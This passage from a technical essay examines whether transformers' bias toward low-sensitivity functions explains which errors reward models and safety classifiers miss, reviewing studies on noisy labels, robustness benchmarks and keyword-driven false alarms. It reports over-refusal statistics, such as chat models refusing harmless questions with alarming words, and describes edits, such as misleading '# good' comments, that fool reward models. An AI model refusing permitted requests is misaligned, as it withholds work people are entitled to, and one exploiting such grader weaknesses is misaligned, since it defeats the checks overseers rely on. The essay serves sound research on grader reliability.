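The methods also favor low degree. Kang and colleagues tuned their search to subsets of up to five words, and Butler and colleagues fit decision trees, whose depth limits how large an interaction they can contain. A good fit leaves little variance unexplained, but that remainder can still matter for average sensitivity. Butler and colleagues measured the grouping of interactions once their approximation explained 90 percent of the variance. If the remaining 10 percent belonged to subsets of 256 words, it could add as much as 25.6 to the average sensitivity.

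Averaging over masks also hides what happens near the original text. Random masks remove about half the words, and the result is rarely something a person would write. Suppose an answer is correct only if ten particular words are all present. A random mask keeps all ten only once in 1,024 cases, so the rule's average sensitivity is only 0.02. Yet in the original text, changing any one of the ten makes the answer wrong. Such a rule would barely show up among the 200 largest coefficients. This is the same problem as with AND, and it affects exactly the inputs where sharp failures occur.

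These expansions describe what a model has learned, which may differ from the correct labelling. If a model failed to learn an interaction among six words, its expansion would look simple because of that failure. Finding the distinctions a model misses requires comparing its responses to particular edits with the correct answers, and its average sensitivity cannot replace that comparison.

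## The case that the bias predicts what reward models and classifiers miss

The claim that a bias toward low sensitivity predicts what graders miss depends on five premises:

1. Reward models and safety classifiers are transformers.
2. Developers train them on a limited amount of noisy data.
3. Several rules fit those data about equally well.
4. Among these rules, training tends to pick one that is smoother, meaning less sensitive, than the correct rule.
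5. The distinctions that the smoother rule loses are those where the correct label changes fastest, so that many different one-token edits would each change it.

If all five are true, a grader should make more errors on texts where the correct label is more sensitive. The first premise is nearly always true, although most of the evidence for the bias comes from small networks trained from scratch, and graders usually start from pretrained decoders. The other four need more support.

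### No direct measurement

A direct test would collect pairs of texts with known labels, estimate how many small edits would change each correct label, and check whether graders miss more where that number is higher. No published study seems to have done this for a reward model or safety classifier, or even measured one's average sensitivity, so the case rests on inference. In the nearest result, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell found that RoBERTa made more errors on movie reviews with higher block sensitivity.

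Some studies measure related properties of reward models. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the better of two responses to remove formatting, padding or a distinctive tone, and records how far the model's preference moves. These edits keep the content, so a large movement indicates a false distinction. *TDRM* (2025) divides the change in score between successive reasoning steps by the distance between the model's internal representations of those steps. This shows how smoothly the score changes from step to step, but not how changing a token would affect it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to a prompt. This covers every token, but a one-token answer has no surrounding text whose meaning the token could change.

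### Noisy preference data

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) offers some support for the premises about data. The researchers trained reward models on a public set of preference judgements after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of pairs. Swapping 10 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank faster, halving at about 16 percent swapped labels for DeBERTa, an encoder, and at about 33 percent for Gemma-2-2B, a larger decoder. A developer who checks only accuracy can therefore miss substantial differences between models' scores.

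With half the labels swapped, the data contain no information about which response is better, yet the model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on clean labels. Length is a very insensitive property of a text because replacing one word barely changes it. The result therefore also fits the premise that training favors smooth rules.

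Swapped labels are label noise, though, and the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on sparse functions were robust to it. The argument is stronger for feature noise, which corrupts the inputs.

### Training on corrupted inputs

Peters and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of premises 3 and 4. They drew random bit strings, labelled them with a target rule, and then flipped each bit with probability p. They trained networks on the corrupted strings with the original labels, then tested whether the networks could label clean strings correctly. A comparable text dataset would pair people's judgements of responses with copies of those responses in which some words are wrong.

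Low sensitivity helps when the noise appears only at test time. If a network learned from clean strings, flipping each bit of the test strings with probability p raises its error rate by at most p times its average sensitivity. With a flip rate of 10 percent and an average sensitivity of 1, the increase is at most ten percentage points.

Noise during training can do something worse, which is to make the correct rule a poor predictor of the training labels. Many original strings X could have produced a given corrupted string z. With labels written as +1 and −1, the best guess is the label that the more probable originals share:

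$$f_N^*(z)=\operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Z=z]\big).$$

For some rules, including the parity of k bits and the majority of an odd number of bits, this best guess is the rule itself. In the case of parity, this is because noise weakens its correlation with the label but leaves it positive for any flip rate below 50 percent.

Transformers did well on both kinds of rule. At each noise level, Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs on 2,000 examples of a sparse majority. The majority depended on three of 50 bits, five of 20, or five of 40. At modest noise levels, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the highest possible accuracy. Transformers also learned the four-bit parity more often than LSTMs did.

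The results differed for random juntas. Peters and colleagues tested 3,200 of these functions, each depending on five to seven of ten bits, with flip rates from 0 to 30 percent. The transformers were nearly as accurate as possible on corrupted strings and overfitted little, but they generally failed to learn the target and so made errors on clean strings. They tended to do worse when the target was much more sensitive than the rule that best predicted labels from corrupted strings. But as the difference in sensitivity grew, this rule also became more accurate on the corrupted data, which would make any learner more likely to learn it. The researchers acknowledge that this confounds the result.

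The problem cannot arise if (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, the probability that all k relevant bits are intact, is above ½. The best guess is then to apply the correct rule to the string as it stands, whatever that rule is. For functions of six bits, this holds for flip rates up to about 11 percent. Consistent with this, Peters and colleagues found that the best predictor and the target were nearly always the same at rates below about 10 percent.

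At higher noise rates, the best predictor is usually smoother than the target. For random functions of many bits, the researchers derived a formula that puts the predictor's normalised average sensitivity at about 0.34 with 20 percent noise and 0.24 with 30 percent, compared with 0.5 for the target. They found no exceptions among several million random functions of five to eight bits, although they constructed one.

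### The trap

Peters and colleagues wanted to separate the bias from the wrong rule's advantage in accuracy, so they looked for a function that is more sensitive than its best noisy predictor but almost as accurate on corrupted data. They chose one that depends on eight of the 14 input bits and used a flip rate of 20 percent. The values in the table follow from the definitions of the two rules.

| Rule | Label is 1 if the number of ones is | Average sensitivity | Accuracy on corrupted strings | Accuracy on clean strings |
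|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 or 4 | 3.5 | 62.0% | 100% |
| Trap (best noisy predictor) | 2, 3 or 4 | 2.6 | 62.4% | 89% |

The transformers moved toward the trap. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but they did so by memorising the training data.

An extra term in the loss let transformers learn the target, but the paper describes this term inconsistently. According to the abstract, it penalises high-sensitivity solutions. According to the section on the experiment, it penalises low-sensitivity ones and is written as −λI[f̂], where I[f̂] is the average sensitivity of the network's current function. Training minimises the loss, so the minus sign rewards sensitivity. This second account fits the result, because the target is the more sensitive rule and a penalty on high sensitivity would make it harder to learn.

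The reward for sensitivity worked only within a narrow range of λ, and it failed on another function, the majority of four bits among 30, with ties counted as 1. At a flip rate of 32 percent, the best predictor on corrupted strings outputs 1 whenever any of the four bits is 1. This rule is about two percentage points more accurate than the majority function on corrupted strings but wrong on a quarter of clean ones, and the transformers learned it despite the reward.

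The trap is fairly good evidence for premise 4. Two rules fitted the data almost equally well, the transformers approached the less sensitive one, and rewarding sensitivity changed the outcome. But the evidence covers only one function at one noise rate, and a preference for low degree would predict the same choice, since average sensitivity is a kind of average degree. Peters and colleagues also caution that many of their effects require noise rates that natural datasets may not have, and that noise affecting several bits together could behave differently.

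Some developers also make reward models smoother on purpose. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalizes differences between the scores at adjacent tokens, even when the later token carries important information. The paper acknowledges that this may make the scores less accurate at those tokens. The penalty smooths scores within a single response, so it may not bring the scores of two alternative responses closer together.

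### A failure that needs several words at once

Noise can hide a sharp failure. Suppose a text is harmful exactly when it contains all of k particular words, and each word appears in half of all texts, independently of the others. Corruption then adds each absent word, or removes each present one, with probability 0.1. If a grader sees all k words in the corrupted text, each was in the original with probability 0.9, so the original is harmful with probability 0.9<sup>k</sup>.

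| Words required | Chance that the original was harmful when all the words are visible | Best yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | harmful |
| 3 | 73% | harmful |
| 6 | 53% | harmful |
| 7 | 48% | acceptable |
| 10 | 35% | acceptable |

Once k reaches 7, the best yes-or-no predictor never flags a text, because a text with one of the words missing is even less likely to be harmful. A learner with no bias toward smooth rules would also stop flagging if it had enough of these data and was trained only to maximize accuracy.

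A probability score would still rise when the seventh word appears. With seven required words, about 0.8 percent of all texts are harmful. The probability that a text is harmful is 5 percent when six of the words are visible and 48 percent when all seven are. A classifier with its cut-off at 30 percent would flag a text with all seven, and a reward model could give it a much lower score. The usual training losses reward accurate probabilities, so noise alone doesn't stop a grader from responding to the seventh word. For the bias to cause a miss, it would have to flatten the jump from 5 to 48 percent, and Peters and colleagues' accuracy measurements don't show whether it does.

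The threshold of seven also depends on the assumptions. If each word appears in only a fifth of texts, a visible word is genuine 69 percent of the time, and the best predictor stops flagging at two words. If corruption can remove words but never add them, seeing all k words proves that the text is harmful, and the best predictor flags it for any k. Typing errors are closer to the second case, since a random error will rarely produce the missing word. Bit flips therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary noise in text hides conjunctions.

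### Whether smoothing removes the most sensitive labels

Premise 5 is harder to defend, even for bit strings. Parity and AND both have a sensitivity of 7 at the string of seven ones. At a flip rate of 10 percent, the best noisy predictor gets this string wrong under AND, as in the example with seven words, but right under parity, because the visible parity is correct about 60 percent of the time.

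Under parity, strings two flips away have the original label again, while under AND every other string has the opposite label. So the sensitivity at an input doesn't determine whether noise will hide its label. Noise is most likely to hide the labels of isolated exceptions, where nearly all similar inputs have the other label. Premise 5 would be better if it covered only these exceptions. But they are also rare, which makes misses on them harder to attribute to sensitivity.

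### Missed distinctions in reward models

RM-Bench provides the broadest evidence that reward models miss distinctions, and *RightDiff* (2026) still uses it to test for insensitivity to subtle differences. Liu and colleagues used a different method to produce the wrong answers in each of its four parts. The table gives the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score of nearly 40 reward models in 2024.

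| Part | Prompts | The wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | has factual errors inserted by GPT-4o | 69.5% |
| Math | 529 | is another attempt by GPT-4o that reaches the wrong result | 60.6% |
| Code | 228 | is another attempt by GPT-4o that fails the tests | 54.5% |
| Safety | 441 | complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one | 95.7% |

These averages include pairs in which one answer has a more attractive style. When the styles matched, the model was right 74.7 percent of the time across the four parts. If it was always right when it detected the difference between the answers and guessed when it didn't, it missed the difference in about half of these pairs. Accuracy also doesn't show how close the two scores were, so the nearly tied cat answers would count as a success.

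The ranking of the four parts by accuracy partly fits the case. Accuracy was lowest on code, where one wrong operator can break a program, and highest on safety, where the two answers have almost nothing in common. Similarly, a 340-billion-parameter reward model that scores correctness separately from verbosity gave clearly different correctness scores to right and wrong answers only on safety, while the scores overlapped heavily on math and code. But two attempts at a math or coding problem can differ throughout, so these errors don't show that a model overlooked a small edit. Checking a program is also harder than recognising a refusal, which could explain some of the gap.

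Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, match the prediction more closely. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), rewording or padding a solution changed the scores of two such models, one from Qwen and one from Skywork, by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. When the reasoning was corrupted, some of the Qwen model's scores fell by the full 1 point, but many others hardly moved. The Skywork model generally penalized corrupted reasoning less. Low sensitivity could explain both why the models were steady under rewording and why they missed errors.

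The bias doesn't explain which errors the reward models missed, though. When the researchers paired solutions with the wrong questions, Skywork's model typically lowered its score by about 0.8, while the scores from Qwen's model mostly stayed the same. Both models are transformers, so a bias that all transformers share cannot account for the difference.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied how much graders of mathematical solutions use the question. In one experiment, a small language model averaged 24.8 percent on four sets of problems. The researchers then had a reward model choose the best of eight attempts at each problem, and changed what it could see:

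| What the reward model saw | Average accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| the question and the solution | 35.2% |
| the solution only | 32.2% |
| the solution with another problem's question | 24.0% |

The reward model still provided about 70 percent of the improvement when the question was deleted. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, which suggests they could miss a coherent solution to the wrong problem. But deleting the question is a large edit, and solutions often repeat enough of the question for a grader to check the work.

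The effect of a smaller edit in the same study is evidence against the case. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed a reward model's scores more than deleting the whole question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. New numbers usually make the old solution wrong, so the model responded strongly to a change of a few tokens that should affect its score.

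*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a learned reward can detect tiny errors. The researchers took 100 correct responses in each of four domains and made each one wrong with the smallest change that a fixed rule could find. In math, they replaced the final number. In programs, they changed one operator or constant, such as turning an equality test into an inequality test. In database queries, they altered one component, such as the sort order. The correct version got the higher reward in 91.5 to 100 percent of comparisons, and the errors changed the reward more than adding a harmless comment at the start did.

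A working program resembles a conjunction, because changing any one of many operators would break it. Premise 5 predicts misses on these inputs, yet the reward model rarely missed the change. The edits may have been unusually easy to notice, since a new final number can contradict the steps before it and a flipped operator can make a program look odd. Even so, the result shows that a learned reward can detect a one-token error in a text where sensitivity is high.

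### Missed distinctions in safety classifiers

The evidence on safety classifiers is thinner, because most tests compare whole prompts or responses that differ in many places. XSTest, one of the more relevant benchmarks, mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?" Replacing the last two words of that question could make it harmful. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 score of 92.91 out of 100 on XSTest for a classifier much smaller than the eight-billion-parameter models it outperformed. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags.) Small transformers can evidently learn many distinctions that depend on a few words.

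In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, the best classifier correctly accepted 87 percent of safe responses to safe prompts, but it also accepted a substantial share of harmful responses to such prompts. This failure to distinguish harmful responses from safe ones is a more serious weakness, but the bias does not clearly predict it, because a harmful response usually differs from a safe one in far more than one token.

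Classifiers also react to small edits that should make no difference. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), most classifiers flagged clearly non-toxic replies more often when "they" was changed to "you". Tests that only check whether a grader ranks the better answer higher can miss this kind of error, because a reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still give different scores to equally good answers, as *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) proves.

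Some developers now train graders on pairs of examples that isolate the relevant distinction. The training pool for the classifier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) contains 155,769 harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. Each counterpart keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but changes the intent. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses pairs of solutions that are identical up to the first error. If this training removes the misses without a change in architecture, premises 2 and 3, which concern the data, matter more to the case than any preference built into transformers.

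## The case that missed failures have other causes

Someone can accept that transformers favor low-sensitivity functions but deny that this explains what graders miss. They could argue that graders often react too much to small edits, the opposite of what the bias seems to predict, and that most misses come instead from pretraining and flawed training data.

### Edits that should not matter

*reWordBench* applies 28 kinds of edit to pairs of responses from an older benchmark. The edits should leave the better response better, and the paper measures how often ten reward models still rank it higher. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models before and after six of the edits.

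| Edit | Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Skywork-Critic, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| quotation marks around prompt and responses | 91% to 92% | 95% to 95% |
| paraphrase by a language model | 91% to 75% | 92% to 82% |
| look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% to 59% | 92% to 59% |
| answer formats swapped between two math solutions | 95% to 73% | 97% to 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% to 93% | 99% to 99% |
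| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% to 22% | 99% to 42% |

The misleading comments in the last row lowered the accuracy of all ten models by at least 35 percentage points, while quotation marks lowered no model's accuracy by more than two. Accuracy understates the problem because some edits changed the scores a lot without changing which response scored higher.

These are clear false distinctions, but they don't show that reward models have high average sensitivity. The most damaging edits changed many tokens at once, and deleting one random word did little harm. A model that counted "# good" comments would fail the last test badly, even though counting resembles MAJORITY, which has low sensitivity on long strings.

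### Alarming words in harmless prompts

Safety training produces a similar error. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests chat models on 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and on 200 unsafe counterparts made by minimal edits. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 22 percent. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in harmless settings, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of all the safe questions. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models react too strongly to particular words.

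Those models are now old, but newer models and safety classifiers still make the same error. *OR-Bench* (2024) automated the writing of such prompts and collected 80,000 of them. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) based a criminal-law version on that collection. *PGuard* (2026) compared several classifiers on XSTest and OR-Bench, and their average false-positive rates ranged from about 6 to 22 percent. PGuard's own classifiers flagged only 4 to 5 percent of prompts in ordinary harmless traffic, so tests full of alarming words exaggerate the everyday rate.

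Classifiers tend to raise more false alarms when a prompt contains more alarming words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite classifier wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of harmless prompts with one suspicious phrase and 10.6 percent of those with three. A classifier's false alarm rate evidently also depends on the test. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of these prompts, but *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 classifiers on different material, found that ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they let unsafe content through.

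In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) come closest to measuring the effect of a single word. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that chat models refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful association. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an uninfluential word changed them by at most 2 points. The right response was the same before and after, so a large change in refusals from a synonym is a false distinction in the strict sense.

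Single words don't explain every false alarm. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that about half of the harmless comments GPT-4o called toxic contained no offensive terms.

### Features learned in pretraining

The theory defines sensitivity in terms of changes to raw tokens, but a grader that starts from a pretrained model learns its task from vectors in which earlier layers have already combined many tokens. In an extreme case, one entry of the final vector might already hold the parity of 40 bits. The label would then have degree 40 as a function of the bits but degree 1 as a function of the vector. Gradient descent would not have to search for the right subset of bits, because that entry matches the label. Conversely, if pretraining has discarded the first bit, even FIRST becomes hard to learn from the vector.

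Zhang and colleagues found a direction of this sort in chat models, where a rule that mentions thousands of words had become a position along one line. Using 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, they appended either an alarming word or a neutral one to the same prompt and compared the model's internal vectors at the point where its answer begins. For 21 of the 24 alarming words, the average shift from the neutral vector to the alarming one pointed nearly the same way as the overall average, with a cosine between 0.82 and 0.96 (1 would mean identical directions). Pushing the vectors further along this direction raised refusal rates by 4 to 39 percentage points across the eight models.

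Most of the shift at the alarming word's own position was specific to that word, so the common direction emerges only in later layers. Counting token changes would not reveal this direction. But it responds to alarming words even in harmless prompts. Pretraining and later training can make a distinction easy for a model to use even when it is the wrong one.

Studies of what models learn from ambiguous examples also suggest that raw-token sensitivity is a poor guide to what they learn. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes a finding by Lovering and colleagues (2021) that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model: how easily the feature can be read off the pretrained vectors, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it.

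*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested two GPT-3 models with labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. The models strongly preferred to label by sentiment rather than by sentence length or whether a word such as "food" appeared. If they had preferred rules with low sensitivity to raw tokens, they should have favored length, which changing one word barely affects. But on pairs of sentences, the model without instruction training tended to prefer shallow cues such as shared words. On a dataset of toxic comments, the task closest to safety classification, neither model showed a clear preference. The models also learned from examples in their prompts, whereas developers train graders by changing the weights.

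*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on data that fitted both a grammatical rule and a simple surface rule. RoBERTa tended to follow the grammatical rule only after pretraining on abundant data, so the same architecture can favor different rules depending on its pretraining.

Those who think the bias explains missed failures can reply that it also applies during pretraining, so a transformer may never learn highly sensitive features. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell's results partly support both sides, since block sensitivity predicted RoBERTa's errors on movie reviews but not which tasks it did well on. Pretraining therefore weakens the case for raw-token sensitivity as a measure of task difficulty more than it weakens the case for it as a predictor of errors on particular inputs.

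### Absent examples, unnoticed errors and surface cues

A grader may also miss a failure because its training data contained no examples of it, which would explain the miss without any bias toward low-sensitivity functions. If a failure appears in one of every 10,000 preference pairs on average, a dataset of 10,000 pairs has a 37 percent chance of containing no examples of it.

Annotators can overlook failures that the data do contain. Suppose people compare a short, correct answer with a longer, wrong one. They notice the error in a share q of pairs and then choose the correct answer. When they don't notice it, they choose the shorter answer only 40 percent of the time. The correct answer then wins with probability

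$$q+0.4(1-q),$$

which is below ½ whenever q is below one in six. A learner that fitted these judgements perfectly would prefer the wrong answer. If the answers are equally long and annotators who miss the error pick at random, a lead of 0.01, like the one in the cat example, is what a perfect learner would give if annotators noticed the error in one pair in 200.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the influence of the data from people's preferences and from the model's own reliance on surface cues. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote responses to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The researchers then compared three measurements:

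- how often people had chosen responses with the feature in a sample of 2,500 training pairs
- which version people chose when the feature was the main difference
- which version four reward models trained on that data chose

On average, people slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while reward models favored them (+0.36). The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15 percent for list formatting, which people also liked.

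The training data contain a plausible source of the jargon error. When only one of two responses used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. Under the usual training loss, a model that learned nothing else would give jargon a lead of

$$\log\frac{0.544}{0.456}\approx 0.18 .$$

This is only mild confidence, but in a pair that differs in nothing else, it determines the ranking every time. A reward model can therefore turn a slight statistical tendency into a near-universal preference without overestimating the tendency. The decorated cat answer also led the correct one by 0.18. That grader may have learned from different data, but the matching margin shows that even a weak surface cue can outweigh a 0.01 lead for correctness.

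Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had one of the features added. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 for list formatting and agreement with the user. The architecture stayed the same, so the data must have caused at least some of the original errors.

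The bias may still play a role, since a preference for smooth rules might help explain why models rely on length so readily. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't measure sensitivity or test one-word errors, so we can't tell from their results how much the bias contributes. The results show that a developer should check the data before attributing a failure to the architecture.

### Fewer false distinctions, more missed ones

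Trying to make a grader less sensitive can cause it to miss failures. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows why this can happen to any classifier trained to keep its label under all sufficiently small changes. Simple measures of a change's size don't match how much it alters the meaning.

Replacing "never" with "always" in "never mix bleach and ammonia" changes one word and reverses the advice. The paraphrase "don't combine ammonia with bleach" changes the word in all five positions but keeps the advice. A classifier that gives the same label after any one-word replacement in the original sentence will miss the reversal, but it may still label the paraphrase differently. To guarantee the same label for the paraphrase, it would have to keep its label after any five replacements, which means giving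 every five-word sentence the same label.

A better measure of distance would place each text closer to every text with the same correct label than to any text with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the original task, because a program that had it could label any new text correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

They tested the trade-off on images of handwritten digits. An automated search tried to turn one digit into another by changing a few pixels, about 26 on average when it succeeded. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70 percent of human judges agreed on a new label. On these images, an ordinary network gave the new label 80 percent of the time, while five networks built to resist small changes gave it only 27 to 58 percent of the time. Another network was mathematically guaranteed to be 87 percent accurate,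 measured against the original labels, when every pixel could change by a limited amount. It gave the label people chose for only 12 percent of 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand within that limit.

Excessive smoothness did little damage on the standard test because the dataset contained few, if any, such in-between images. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but the networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one. That network was convolutional, so a network doesn't have to be a transformer to miss distinctions this way.

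The same thing can happen with text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found that training models against false distinctions could make them miss more real ones when judging whether one sentence implies another or whether two sentences are paraphrases. Teaching the models which edits preserve the label and which change it partly solved the problem by making them more resistant to both errors, so the trade-off isn't fixed for a given architecture.

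For reward models, the evidence is only suggestive. *reWordBench* trained a reward model with an added penalty of ten times the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score. The table compares this model with one trained in the standard way.

| Part of the benchmark | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, with penalty | Edited pairs, standard | Edited pairs, with penalty |
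|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

As the trade-off predicts, accuracy on the original pairs fell in all four parts, including Chat Hard, where the differences between responses are subtle. But adding the paraphrases as training data without the penalty had already lowered accuracy on Chat Hard to 67.5 percent, so the penalty accounts for only about a quarter of the fall there. The original benchmark also contains giveaways, such as a different answer format for correct math solutions, and a model that stops relying on them can score lower without becoming worse at judging responses.

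Comparisons between chat models give mixed evidence on whether models that miss fewer harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless borderline questions, with a rank correlation of 0.84. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found practically no correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones (−0.10). Changing a single model's cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other, but models also differ in judgement, so one model can make more of both errors than another. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biological research prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but hardly distinguished riskier prompts from safer ones.

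### Smooth on average, steep in places

Defenders of the bias can reply that false distinctions don't refute it, since a function can be smooth on average and still change steeply in a few directions. FIRST on 40 bits ignores 39 of them, but its output changes whenever the remaining one does. A classifier that flags any request containing "kill" behaves much the same way.

| Request | Correct decision | Keyword rule |
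|---|---|---|
| stop a Python process | accept | accept |
| kill a Python process | accept | flag |
| help a person | accept | accept |
| kill a person | flag | flag |

Changing "stop" to "kill" in the first request makes the rule draw a distinction where it shouldn't. The rule flags the second request whether it says "a Python process" or "a person", so it misses a real distinction. Refusing a harmless prompt looks like overreaction, but it can also be a failure to account for the words that make the prompt harmless.

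The reply is sound, and some of the evidence supports it. Zhang and colleagues found that a few words had large effects and others had almost none. The Fourier studies of pretrained models also found that a few small groups of words explained most of the output.

Even so, a preference for low sensitivity leaves a good deal unpredicted. As with sparse parities, the 40 rules that each copy one of 40 bits are equally sensitive, so the preference doesn't determine which one a transformer learns. It also doesn't predict which word a grader will overreact to or ignore. That depends on the training data and the pretrained features, which are the main causes in the opposing view.

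A bias toward low average sensitivity doesn't favor the keyword rule over the correct one. If one bit records whether the verb is "kill" and another records whether the target is a person, the keyword rule uses only the first bit and the correct rule is the AND of both. Both rules have an average sensitivity of 1. A bias toward low degree does favor the keyword rule, which has degree 1, while AND has degree 2. But a linear classifier that adds up a weight for each word would have the same bias, so finding a keyword rule in a grader is little evidence for a bias peculiar to transformers.

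## Which failures are highly sensitive and which are only rare

Some of the disagreement about graders comes from two meanings of "sharp". A failure is sharp at a point if one small edit to that text reverses the correct label. The cat answers are an example. This is pointwise sensitivity, the value of s(f,x) at a single input. A rule is sharp on average if single edits reverse the label in many texts. Average sensitivity measures this, and most of the results on PARITY concern it.

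### Four patterns

Suppose a label depends on certain tokens, and each token is present in half of all texts, independently of the others. If one token decides the label, the label behaves like FIRST and has an average sensitivity of 1. If the label depends on whether more than half of 101 tokens are present, it behaves like MAJORITY and has an average sensitivity of about 8. If the label is the parity of k tokens, its average sensitivity is k.

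A conjunction takes slightly more work. If a text is harmful only when it contains all of k tokens, the combination with all k has a sensitivity of k, and each of the k combinations that lack exactly one has a sensitivity of 1. The other combinations have a sensitivity of 0, so the average is

$$\frac{k+k}{2^k}=k\,2^{1-k}.$$

These figures, and those in the table, are original calculations, not published findings about text.

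| Pattern | Average sensitivity | Highest sensitivity at any text | Texts where some single change reverses the label | Texts with the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one decisive token | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| all of 10 tokens | 0.02 | 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| more than half of 101 tokens | 8 | 51 | 16% | 50% |
| parity of 10 tokens | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% |

The conjunction and the parity of ten tokens have the same peak, but the parity's average is 512 times as high. A grader that accepts a harmful text containing all ten parts has failed at a point as sharp as any under the parity. Even so, the theorems about parity don't make this rule hard. Its average sensitivity is far below that of FIRST, and about 99 percent of texts have a sensitivity of 0.

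The average sensitivity of 0.02 depends on how common the parts are. If each part appears in 90 percent of texts, all ten appear together in 35 percent, and the average rises to 3.9. A working program resembles this case, since most of its operators are correct most of the time. The rule is then fairly sensitive on average, but the training data also contain many examples of it. That may be why the learned reward in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* rarely missed a changed operator, though one study can't establish this.

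### What it costs to ignore a rare pattern

A grader can do well in training while ignoring a rare conjunction. In the ten-part example, one text in 1,024 is harmful. A classifier that gives every text that probability of harm has an average loss of 0.011 bits. Under the other three patterns, a classifier that ignores the relevant tokens has an average loss of one bit, about 90 times as much.

The same arithmetic applies to reward models. If one preference pair in 1,000 depends on a conjunction, a model that scores both responses in those pairs equally adds 0.001 bits to its average loss per pair. Learning a weak but common cue can reduce the loss by as much. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a slight preference for jargon in training data, and learning it reduces the loss by about 0.0056 bits on each pair in which only one response uses jargon. If a fifth of all pairs are of this kind, learning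 the jargon cue lowers the average loss slightly more than learning the perfectly reliable conjunction does.

The choice of training pairs therefore strongly affects what a reward model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, the model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format but not subtle differences in truthfulness.

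Several papers on reward models raise a similar concern about rare groups of examples, but none of their arguments depends on how sensitive the rule behind those examples is. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that the parts of a model that handle rare preferences get little training signal, which makes their predictions overconfident and inconsistent. This is part of a proposed framework, so it is more an argument than a finding. *PAFO* (2026) assumes that a reward model trained on all users' data mostly learns what the majority prefers, so it trains copies of the model further on each minority group's data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that averaging over users whose circumstances the model can't observe may hide the patterns that hold within each group.

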